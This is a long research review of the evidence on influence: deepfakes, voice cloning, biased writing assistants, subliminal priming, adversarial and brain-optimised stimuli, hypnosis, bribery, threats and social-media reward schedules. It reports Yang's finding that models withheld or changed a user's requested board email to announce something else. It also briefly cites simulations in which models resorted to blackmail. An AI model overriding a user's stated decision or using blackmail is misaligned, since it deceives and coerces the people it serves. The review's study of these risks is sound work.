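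Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the witness less believable. In the first experiment, they changed her accent from British to Indian, expecting British participants to trust her less. Instead, the accusation became more convincing, possibly because people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Discrediting her reduced the video's influence, but even combined with the warning, it only halved the effect compared with an unflagged video of the doctor.

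A possible explanation is that people prefer a complete account of an event to one with a gap in it. If the warning discredits their only answer to who was driving, they may keep using that answer until they get another. Supplying the true account might then work better than a label, but these experiments did not test that. Labels on real platforms may also be less effective than these warnings, which appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds.

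### Faces, voices and false identity

A convincing fake may influence people because a spoken request persuades better than the same request in writing, or because they think the request comes from someone they know, such as their employer or their daughter. The deepfake experiments did not test these two effects separately. Their control groups heard no confession or accusation, and a written accusation might have worked nearly as well. The people in the videos were also strangers to the participants.

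Altering a face can influence people without giving them a false belief about whose face it is. In *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues (2008) digitally blended photographs of politicians with photographs of the voters judging them. In the week of Florida's 2006 election for governor, they showed the two candidates to a national sample of voters who did not know them. The voters preferred the candidate blended with their own face and did not notice the manipulation.

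The effect was weaker when voters had more information. Shortly before the 2004 presidential election, blending did not change the preferences of strong supporters of either party, but independents and weak partisans preferred the candidate who resembled them. In a third experiment, party and policy mattered much more than the face, which had a significant effect only for unfamiliar candidates. All three experiments measured evaluations and stated preferences, so they do not show how many votes a blended photograph would change.

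A cloned voice gives the speaker a false identity. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice and the original for the same person about 80% of the time. They identified AI-generated voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% if half the recordings were artificial.

Criminals already use AI-generated voices. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages to win people's trust and then get into their accounts. In the best-known case, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with what looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Police believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage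 in advance, so the call may have involved little real dialogue.

According to news reports, the Arup employee was suspicious of a written message about the payment until the call removed those doubts. This suggests that realistic faces and voices can serve as proof of a false identity. But a false identity often works without them. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses in 2024 from business email compromise, in which fraudsters typically pose as an executive or supplier by email.

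Fraud cases show that impersonation can cause large losses, but not how often it succeeds, because police and journalists seldom hear about failed attempts. To separate the effect of a voice from the effect of a familiar identity, an experiment would need to send the same harmless request by text and by voice, each from both a familiar and an unfamiliar identity. The uplift from voice cloning is how much more compliance it produces than a fraudulent email does.

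### AI-generated political advertising

Political campaigns, including some in the 2026 US midterm elections, have paid to promote AI-generated ads. Their spending is a rough measure of how widely the ads were shown, but it is not evidence that the ads changed any votes.

Campaigns may have used AI to make ads they would otherwise have filmed, in which case voters saw about as many ads but the ads cost less to make. A spending total also does not distinguish a synthetic landscape from a fabricated speech by an opponent. To estimate the ads' effect on voting, researchers would need to randomly assign areas to AI-generated ads, conventional ads or no ads, and then compare the votes.

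### How writing suggestions change opinions

Unlike an ad, a writing assistant suggests words for users to present as their own. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, according to Röttger and colleagues. If an assistant suggests one side's arguments more often, users may include those arguments and then move towards the view they have expressed.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call the influence of biased writing suggestions "latent persuasion" and compare it to a default, since a biased assistant makes one opinion easier to express. In their experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group had an assistant that favoured social media, another had an assistant that criticised it, and a control group wrote without help.

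People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in a given sentence. Their own opinions also shifted towards that side. When surveyed later, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the presence of an assistant alone cannot explain the result.

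Laziness explains only part of the effect on people's writing. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. The assistant most influenced people who finished quickly, but it also clearly affected the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a strong bias to see what was possible, so an ordinary assistant with a slight slant would probably have less influence.

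Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with the two autocomplete experiments that moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote with a biased assistant, some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and some had no help. The assistant had more influence than the list, so new information alone does not account for the effect.

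The 2023 study had asked participants about their original opinions only after they had finished writing. Williams-Ceci and colleagues corrected this weakness in their second experiment, with 1,097 people, by measuring opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

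Telling people about the bias, either before they wrote or straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Warnings worked better for deepfakes, where a specific warning removed part of the effect. Viewers who learn that a video is fake know what to disregard, whereas someone who has written an essay with a biased assistant would have to work out which of their own thoughts came from it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear beside each suggestion to be useful.

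Researchers do not yet know why writing with a biased assistant changes opinions. Williams-Ceci describes three possibilities:

- People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because a mismatch feels uncomfortable.
- They may infer their opinion from their own text, as an outside reader would.
- The suggested arguments may simply come to mind more easily when a survey asks for their view.

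The roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions shifted too, so adopting the assistant's exact words does not seem essential. They may have taken up its ideas in their own words. *Reactive Writers* suggests how this could happen. Suggestions draw a writer's attention while they are deciding what to say next, and the writer then develops the idea using personal experience, which makes the assistant's framing feel like their own. That study was not designed to establish cause and effect. The experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term changes, so it is unknown whether the shift fades or grows over months of daily use.

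An assistant can also change what people do by altering a document they asked for. In one experiment by Yang, an assistant replaced a cancellation letter with a suspension letter. Participants rated it as no more likely to be questioning their decision than an assistant that did as they asked. When the assistant objected openly, they readily recognised the attempt to influence them.

The replacement letter was scripted, but real models sometimes make similar changes. Yang tested six models from 2026 in conversations where a user reversed an earlier position and then requested a document. In one scenario, a founder who had been preparing to list a company on the stock market decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The models announced the decision as stated in only 9 of 90 responses. They withheld the email in 45 and announced something else, such as a pause or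 a delay, in 36. Yang built the scenario to provoke this conflict, so these figures do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

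## Subliminal cues and stimuli fitted to the brain

People who write with a biased assistant can read every word it suggests, yet few notice the slant. Popular fears about hidden influence usually concern something different, a message too brief or faint for anyone to see. Discussions of persuasion often confuse these two ideas, and sometimes mix in another from research on computer vision:

- A subliminal stimulus is one that people do not consciously notice at all, such as a word that flashes past too quickly to read.
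- Unnoticed influence comes from something people can easily see or hear, such as background music, without realising that it affects them.
- A brain-optimised stimulus is an image, sound or text that a computer selects or alters until a model of the brain, or of one of its functions, predicts a particular response.

Evidence for one of these does not apply to the others. For example, defaults and search rankings influence people who do not notice them, but that is no reason to think a flashed slogan would work.

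### Vicary's cinema experiment

On 12 September 1957, the market researcher James Vicary told reporters in New York that he had influenced cinema audiences with slogans they could not see. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, he said that a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen for three-thousandths of a second, every five seconds, during showings of the film *Picnic*. He reported sales increases of 57.7% for one product and 18.1% for the other, but later accounts disagree about which figure belongs to which product.

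The BBC's *Does subliminal advertising actually work?* reports that the cinema's manager told a trade paper the experiment had had no impact, and that Vicary confessed in 1962 that he had not done enough research to go public. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* reports that he later admitted making up the data. It also cites a finding that 62% of US adults believe subliminal messages are constantly targeting them. The scare led Britain to ban subliminal advertising, a ban that still stands, and the EU's AI Act now prohibits some uses of subliminal techniques by AI systems.

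### Evidence from thirsty and tired people

Although Vicary's result was a fraud, Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus reported a similar effect in the laboratory in 2006. While participants did a visual task, the screen repeatedly flashed either the brand name "Lipton Ice" or a meaningless string of letters. Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made them more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. In a second experiment, the researchers gave half the participants a salty sweet to make them thirsty, and found the same pattern.

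The proposed explanation is that the flashes make the brand come to mind more easily, and people who already want a drink act on that. The effect should therefore be small for a brand as familiar as Coca-Cola, which comes to mind easily anyway. Strahan, Spencer and Zanna had earlier found, in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, that subliminal cues related to thirst made an advertisement more persuasive, again only for thirsty people.

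*The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues, 2009) tested the idea with tiredness instead of thirst. Its 64 participants played a computer game that secretly flashed one of two invented logos, and could eat dextrose pills of either brand during breaks. Tired participants ate more pills of the brand whose logo had been flashed to them. The experiment measured what people ate rather than what they said they would choose. But the game also flashed the German word for "concentration", to strengthen people's wish to concentrate, so the effect can't be attributed to the logo alone.

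Larger tests have been less favourable. In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, Huestegge first tested 230 people, and some results hinted at an effect. A second experiment, with 146 people made as thirsty as possible, concentrated on the condition that should have worked best and found no effect. The BBC ran a public test under Stroebe's guidance, with 98 people in a theatre, and found no significant effect. That test was weaker evidence, since many participants said they were not thirsty even though they had been given free crisps.

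*Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites a meta-analytic estimate of about r = 0.06 for subliminal persuasion, or a d of about 0.12. An effect of that size would put about 55% of the treatment group above the control group's average. To be useful to an advertiser, the effect would also have to occur outside the laboratory and last until people reached a shop.

### How long subliminal effects last

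In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) found that subliminal brand names influenced thirsty people's choices in a simulated shop, but the effect disappeared when the researchers added a 15-minute delay. Many simpler effects fade much faster. According to a 1996 University of Washington press release, the influence of a single subliminal word lasts about a tenth of a second.

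Some effects last longer. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, found that a barely visible logo helped people recognise the brand's name five seconds later, but they were only about 26 milliseconds faster, and the task didn't involve buying anything. Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* gives about 25 minutes as the upper limit. *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions* describes evidence of lasting effects, including experiments in which people learned to associate a hidden cue with an electric shock. The cue repeatedly came with a shock that people noticed, whereas a flashed slogan has no such consequence.

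It is also hard to confirm that a stimulus was subliminal. Researchers usually ask participants to guess what the hidden stimulus was, and treat guesses no better than chance as evidence that nobody saw it. With few participants and few guesses, this test can easily miss partial awareness. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, combined these tests across studies of hidden words and grammar, and found that participants could identify the words better than chance. Some effects that researchers attribute to unconscious processing may therefore come from partial awareness of the stimulus.

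A warning may protect people from subliminal messages. It seemed to in a 2013 study described by the British Psychological Society, though the researchers cautioned that the link between the warning and the decision was more obvious than it would be in everyday life. Warnings did not help people who wrote with a biased assistant, so such assistants may be harder to resist than subliminal messages, even though they are more familiar and less feared.

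### Visible cues with unnoticed effects

Customers who hear music in a shop may not realise that it affects what they buy. In a British supermarket experiment reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds*, researchers played French and German music over two weeks beside a display of French and German wines. Shoppers bought 40 bottles of French wine and 8 of German when French music played, and 12 of French and 22 of German when German music played. French wine therefore made up 83% of sales with French music and 35% with German music. Only 6 of the 44 customers who answered a questionnaire said that the music had influenced their choice, according to the New York Times (1997).

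The experiment involved only 82 bottles, though, so the result may not be reliable. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) reports that a repeat of the experiment with 435 visitors to a wine store found no significant effect.

Much of the other evidence for unnoticed influence comes from research on behavioural priming, in which people see a word or image in passing and researchers measure whether it changes their later behaviour. For example, employees at a fundraising call centre raised nearly 30% more money after seeing a photograph of a woman winning a race. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues estimate that words connected to an action or goal have an average effect of about d = 0.33 to 0.35. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) later analysed 351 studies in *Priming Behavior* and concluded that behavioural priming is robust.

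New attempts to repeat the experiments give a very different picture. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications and compared them by who had run them:

| Who ran the replication | Number | Significant in the original direction | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with at least one original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
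| Independent teams | 52 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

Original authors might know how to run the procedure properly, or they might analyse their data in ways that favour the expected result. The table does not show which explanation is correct, but the independent teams' confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out even a small average effect in the experiments they repeated. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that the analysis by Dai and colleagues does not support their conclusion, and challenges supporters to demonstrate the effect in new laboratory experiments.

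Publication bias probably explains much of the disagreement. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, cite a review of experiments on reminders of money, in which 62% of standard studies found a positive result but only 11% of preregistered ones did. They also point out that one published estimate for subtle goal reminders in workplaces, d = 0.68, is twice the average effect of openly giving people a goal. It would be surprising if a subtle reminder, such as a photograph of a runner, worked twice as well as an explicit goal.

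People can therefore be influenced without noticing, but the best evidence for this comes from defaults, rankings and writing suggestions, which change the options or information a person uses to decide. Researchers have found it much harder to show that passing cues, which change neither, affect behaviour.

### Altered images that mislead machines and people

Small changes to a photograph can make a computer vision model misclassify it with great confidence, for instance by labelling a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. To make one, a computer repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the probability the model assigns to a wrong answer, while limiting how much the picture changes. An image that fools one model often fools others, which raises the question of whether it could also fool a person.

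Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead ten vision models at once. They first modified the models to blur each image towards its edges, as the human eye does. 38 people saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations were visible, but too small to mislead someone with plenty of time to look.

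Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial images influenced people's answers. Because an altered photograph might cause mistakes simply by looking worse, they also tested the same alterations turned upside down, which spoil the picture about as much without favouring the wrong answer. In other trials, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog", so any preference for "dog" would suggest that the alteration had influenced them.

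In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. Participants compared two altered versions of a photograph and answered a question such as which one looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. They picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than about 1% of its brightness range. But they had to pick one and had no better reason to prefer either, so a very weak impression could decide the answer.

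People and machines may share less than these results suggest. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict how a machine will label an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to the limited choice of labels and to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance. This criticism applies less to the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues and by Veerabadran and colleagues, because they tested whether an alteration shifted people's own judgements, not whether people could guess a machine's answer.

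### Stimuli that drive brain activity

Other researchers have used models to design stimuli that produce a chosen response in the brain. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo (2019) recorded from neurons in V4, a visual area of the brain, while macaque monkeys looked at images. They then generated new images using a neural network that predicted these neurons' responses. Some of the new images made neurons fire at a median of about 39% above the highest rate that ordinary pictures had produced. Others were meant to activate one group of neurons while keeping its neighbours quiet, which worked less well but still gave considerable control.

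Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) did something similar with sentences. They scanned five people reading 1,000 sentences and trained a model, built on the language model GPT-2 XL, to predict how strongly the brain's language network would respond. They used it to search a large collection of text for sentences that should produce very strong or very weak responses. In new participants, the sentences chosen for strong responses raised activity by about 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and those chosen for weak responses lowered it by about 98%.

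Strong responses in the language network came mostly from surprising or slightly ungrammatical sentences, and weak ones from plain, predictable statements. The network seems to be more active when text is difficult to process. A sentence that maximises this activity may therefore be a poor choice for persuasion, where easily understood text has an advantage.

Newer models cover more of the brain and more kinds of input. TRIBE, which researchers at Meta built in 2025, predicts brain activity from a film's pictures, sound and dialogue together, and won that year's Algonauts competition for such predictions. Meta's 2026 successor, TRIBE v2, was trained on scans of more than 700 people and can predict responses in people whose scans were not in its training data. Both models predict the brain's response to a given clip, so anyone who wants a stimulus with a chosen effect would still have to use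 the model to search for one and then test it on people.

| Work | What changed | What is missing for persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | A hurried perception | An effect that survives a normal look at the picture |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | A forced judgement of resemblance | An effect on a question people care about |
| Bashivan and colleagues | The firing of visual neurons in monkeys | Any measured effect on what the monkeys perceived or did |
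| Tuckute and colleagues | Activity in the language network | A change in belief or behaviour |
| TRIBE and TRIBE v2 | Nothing, since they only predict responses | A stimulus designed with the model and tested on people |

None of this work changed a decision that mattered to anyone. The experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues came closer, because their adversary steered choices that earned players a little money, using a model of players' behaviour and no brain data. A company that wants more purchases can also train a system directly on purchase records, so a brain model would be useful only if it provided information that those records do not.

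### Could a better brain model find stronger triggers?

The argument that very powerful stimuli are possible is that behaviour depends on the state of the brain, and what a person sees and hears changes that state. If a person is physically able to do something, there is presumably some brain state that would lead them to do it. A sufficiently accurate model of the brain might therefore be used to find an input that leads to a chosen action, much as optimisation can find an image that leads a vision model to a chosen label. The effects measured so far come from crude models, and the models are improving.

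Images on a screen can put some people's brains into an extreme state. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent nearly 700 people in Japan to hospital, mostly children, many of them with seizures. But only a small minority of viewers were susceptible, and a seizure is a breakdown of normal brain activity. Making someone get up, find a document and sign it would be much harder, because it requires a long sequence of coordinated activity.

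The input may also be too limited. Text and sound have to pass through the senses, and the target can look away. The brain also interprets what it receives using memories and goals that the sender does not control, so the same sentence can frighten one listener and bore another. Visual alterations can work on strangers because people's early visual systems are similar, but decisions depend more on personal history, so a trigger for a decision would probably transfer less well from one person to the next.

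Measurement is another obstacle. The brain scans used to train TRIBE record changes in blood flow, which lag several seconds behind neural activity, and each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Outside a laboratory, a system usually has only a person's clicks and words, and perhaps their voice or a camera image. An optimiser may also find inputs that exploit errors in the model instead of features of the brain. Searching harder makes this worse, because the most extreme predictions are often the least reliable.

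Chaos could also limit prediction. In some systems, such as the weather, small errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. Suppose the error in a brain model doubled every second, a rate invented for illustration. An initial error of one part in a million would grow as large as the signal in about 20 seconds, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Making the model a thousand times more accurate would add only about 10 seconds, so better measurement might improve prediction less than hoped.

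Chaos does not rule out influence, however. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next January, but it is safe to predict that January in Norway will be cold. Similarly, someone's exact brain activity may be unpredictable while their habits remain stable enough to exploit. A system that measures each reaction can also correct its errors, as a video feed does. The argument from chaos therefore applies most strongly to a single message meant to reliably trigger a complicated action, and much less to gradual influence with constant feedback.

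These arguments make complete control through text or sound look very unlikely, but they leave the upper limit of persuasion uncertain. A system might match the most charismatic people in history, or reach millions of people with a message fitted to each, without any hidden trigger in the brain. The evidence on tailoring, however, gives some reason to doubt that fitting messages to individuals would add much.

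### Hypnosis as a test case

Hypnosis is a useful test because it has a reputation for making people do things they otherwise would not. Trevor Thompson and colleagues (2019) combined 85 controlled experiments on pain and found that hypnosis with suggestions of pain relief reduced pain by 42% in highly suggestible people and 29% in moderately suggestible ones. People who were hard to hypnotise benefited little. Words can therefore change an experience as basic as pain, but the effect depends heavily on the listener, who normally has to cooperate.

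Martin Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) tested whether hypnosis could make people do dangerous things. They told participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare fingers and throw acid at an assistant, while secretly taking precautions to prevent injury. Five of six deeply hypnotised participants complied, as did all six members of a comparison group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the researchers not to let anyone get hurt.

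The experiment shows how much people will do for an authority they trust, even without any special technique. Without the comparison group, it would have looked like proof that hypnosis can override a person's will. Researchers would need the same comparison to test any claim that an AI system had found a hypnotic message, because an ordinary request from the same source might work just as well.

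An AI system that studied millions of reactions might discover principles that hypnotists have missed by relying on trial and error, and so find stronger triggers. But hypnosis suggests that it would have difficulty influencing unwilling people. Hypnotists have long known that they get better results with suggestible, willing people in a calm setting, yet this has not given them a method that works on unwilling ones. Similarly, even the favourable studies of subliminal brand names found an effect only in people who already wanted a drink or a boost. Getting people to act on an existing wish may be a different problem from giving them a new one, and more data on the first would not necessarily solve the second.

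## Payments, threats, habit-forming rewards and isolation

Hypnosis and subliminal cues seem to work mainly on people who are willing to cooperate or who already have the relevant wish. It is easier to influence people with payments, because almost everyone already wants money. Bribing someone, threatening them, building an app they check out of habit, or keeping a prisoner awake until they give in can all work without changing the person's opinions. These methods change a person's incentives or condition instead of their reasons.

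### Payments and threats

A payment adds an option, such as approving an application and being £500 richer, while a threat makes an existing option worse, as when a blackmailer will reveal a secret if the person refuses. This makes blackmail coercion, but bribery usually is not, because a person who turns down a bribe is no worse off than before.

Even tiny payments can change what people do. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 9,861 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers with no extra pay scored 1,521 points on average. Paying an extra cent per 100 points raised the average by 33%, to 2,029. Telling workers how well others had done instead raised it by 21%. The task was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would cost to get someone to break a rule.

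Payments can also change beliefs indirectly, by buying people's attention without giving them a reason to believe what they see. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for up to seven hours a week in September 2020. This changed some of their factual beliefs and political attitudes, although they largely went back to Fox News afterwards.

The best evidence on threats comes from lawful warnings. Gerlinde Fellner, Rupert Sausgruber and Christian Traxler (2013) sent different letters to about 50,000 people in Austria who might have been evading the television licence fee. Any letter increased payment substantially, and adding a threat of enforcement increased it further. Adding moral appeals or information about other people's behaviour had no further effect.

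Researchers cannot ethically run a realistic trial of blackmail, so no comparable estimate exists. Blackmail also has weaknesses that an official warning lacks. The target has to believe that the blackmailer will reveal the secret after a refusal and keep it after a payment, but the blackmailer cannot prove that they will stay silent. The target can also go to the police or reveal the secret first.

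### A month of attempts to persuade one man

In June 2025, the newsletter writer for Manifold, a prediction-market site that uses play money, ran an informal experiment on himself. He opened a market on whether the site's users could persuade him to resolve it as "yes". He promised to try very hard to resolve it as "no" and allowed any method except violence and other crimes. At the start, he would have put the chance of "no" at 80%.

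A couple of hundred people traded on the market, and many of them tried to influence the writer. Some threatened him with bad ratings, and he announced that he would not negotiate. Offers of the site's currency failed because he already had plenty. One user threatened to cut off his own toes. Donations to effective charities worked better, and the writer conceded that $10,000 in donations that would not otherwise happen would certainly be enough.

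He gave in for less, after users had pledged about $4,000 to charity by the last day. He estimated that about half of that might have gone to charity anyway. Personal appeals also influenced him. The most persistent user sent him long messages every day, partly written with AI, then met him in person and turned out to be pleasant. This user had a side bet with his son on the result, which the writer later called one of the most persuasive parts of the effort.

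The experiment had only one subject, who had chosen the rules, knew that people were trying to influence him and could decide when he had been persuaded. He also had some reason to give in, since he thought the experiment would be pointless if nothing could persuade him. He was very short of sleep on the final day. Somebody else might have refused $4,000 or accepted $50. Critics objected that his price was low, and that anyone willing to spend $4,000 could have bought the result.

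However, a low price is unsurprising when little is at stake. Resolving a play-money market the wrong way harms almost nobody, so we can infer little from the experiment about what it would take to make an engineer leak a password. The experiment does show that someone can sincerely intend to resist, withstand weeks of argument and pressure, and still give in to a combination of money and personal appeals.

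The writer also concluded that persuasion works like a thermostat, because each effort by one side provoked more effort from the other. This depends on whether the other side knows about the effort. Supporters of "no" could see the offers and respond to them, but people can't counter a bribe they don't know about. Peer pressure can even work the opposite way, as when a few people urge someone to drink and this encourages others to join in.

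### Whether incentives count as persuasion

The most important objection to the experiment is that the money persuaded him, and that any person or system with $4,000 could have done the same. The writer shared this worry, and asked whether the model or the money should get the credit if a researcher gives a model $10,000 to bribe someone.

An experiment could separate the effect of the money from the effect of the AI by comparing an AI's offer with a plain written notice offering the same sum. If the notice persuaded 10 people in 100 and the AI persuaded 16, the money would account for 10 and the AI for the other 6. The AI might do better because its promise seemed more credible, or because it combined the offer with other appeals. If the AI had earned the money itself, the whole effect would be relevant, since its ability to get money would be part of its influence.

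People who exclude incentives from persuasion can point out that a bribe does not change anyone's mind about the act. A clerk who approves a bad application for £500 still thinks it is a bad application. But the clerk has changed their mind about what to do, and people often say that money persuaded someone. Some arguments about whether AI could become "superhuman" at persuasion stem from different definitions of the word, with one side counting only talk and the other including bribery, blackmail and deception.

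A risk assessor does not need to settle the definition, because the approved application does the same damage either way. The label matters only if it determines which tests someone runs. An open bribe need not involve manipulation or coercion, because it gives the clerk a real reason to act, which the clerk can examine and reject. A test for manipulation could therefore miss it.

The method also affects which safeguards would help. A limit on how much an AI system can spend would not prevent a misleading article, and training a model to argue honestly would not stop it from making an honest offer of money. It may be reasonable to assess bribery under fraud or autonomous action instead of persuasion, as long as it is assessed somewhere.

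Bribing 1,000 people at $4,000 each would cost $4 million, whereas sending them all a message costs very little. Bribery is therefore a more plausible way to influence a few people with valuable access than to change an election. Wealthy people and governments can already pay bribes, so AI would add to the risk only by making bribes cheaper to arrange or harder to trace.

### AI agents with money and employees

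Some AI agents now manage money and hire people. Andon Labs runs a shop in San Francisco through an AI agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection.

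Agents can also find workers through an online marketplace. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a site launched in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people for physical tasks. The site holds payments in escrow until the work is done. By its own count, 539,000 people in more than 100 countries registered within two weeks, but that figure doesn't show how many completed a task. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the RentAHuman study found both automated use and abuse, but says that researchers need to repeat it on other platforms before generalising about how common either is.

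These cases show that AI agents can have the access that bribery requires, but not that they are good at bribery, since paying wages for legal work is far easier than persuading someone to betray an employer. Evidence on threats comes mainly from simulations, such as tests published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, in which models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail.

### Unpredictable rewards

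Incentives can come as a long series of small rewards, which can build a habit that continues after the rewards stop. The psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner studied this in the 1950s with animals that could get food by pressing a lever or pecking a disc. They found that behaviour depended on the reinforcement schedule, the rule for when a response earns a reward.

| Schedule | When a response earns a reward | Typical behaviour in animals | Everyday comparison |
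|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After a set number of responses | Fast, with a pause after each reward | A free coffee after every ten |
| Variable ratio | After an unpredictable number of responses | Fast and steady | A slot machine |
| Fixed interval | Once a set time has passed | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches | Checking for a daily delivery |
| Variable interval | Once an unpredictable time has passed | Moderate and steady | Checking for a reply to a message |

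Unpredictable rewards also make behaviour last longer after the rewards end. Suppose each press of a lever has a 10% chance of producing food. Even when the lever is working, there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 presses in a row will produce nothing, so an animal used to this schedule has little reason to stop after 20 failures. If every press had previously produced food, a single failure would be a clear sign that something had changed.

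Different features of social media resemble different reward schedules. Swiping through videos is similar to a variable-ratio schedule, the kind a slot machine uses, because any swipe might bring up something enjoyable and more swipes bring more rewards. Likes on a post are closer to a variable-interval schedule. They arrive over time whether or not the user looks, so checking twice as often does not produce twice as many. A notification signals that a reward may be waiting and can prompt an unplanned check.

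Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people respond to likes as animals respond to food. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 users of Instagram and three discussion sites. In their model, they assumed that people post sooner when they have recently been earning more likes, because waiting then means forgoing more likes. For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model explained the timing of posts better than one in which likes made no difference. The gap between posts was about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when the estimated reward rate was high.

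Those data cannot prove that likes caused the faster posting, because someone on holiday might post more often and also take better photographs. Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes and received likes that seemed to come from other users. They got up to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. Participants waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

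The experiment shows that more likes make people post faster, at least for a short time. It does not show that unpredictability has this effect, because the number of likes varied randomly in both halves. To test that, researchers would need to give one group a steady number of likes and another group a varying number with the same average. Lindström and colleagues also say that their data do not directly show whether heavy use is addictive.

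### Habit and self-control

In psychology, a habit is behaviour that has become automatic, not merely frequent, and can continue even when it conflicts with the person's goals. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) looked for both habits and reward learning in the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting models combined the two. People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, while younger people and women adjusted more to the likes they received.

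If heavy users act mainly from habit, removing the rewards might not change their behaviour much, at least at first. The typical user in this study received only about one like per post, so likes alone probably don't explain why people keep posting. But the habit part of the model only repeats a user's recent pace, and a person might also post at a steady pace because their job requires it.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) provide stronger causal evidence in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid a randomly chosen group to use social media apps and phone browsers less for three weeks, and the group's use fell by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it was still 19 minutes a day below the control group's, which suggests that part of people's ordinary use had been a habit.

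Allcott and colleagues also gave a random group an app for setting limits on their own future use. This group reduced its use by about 16% without being paid to. People who were already using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had little reason to set binding limits. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

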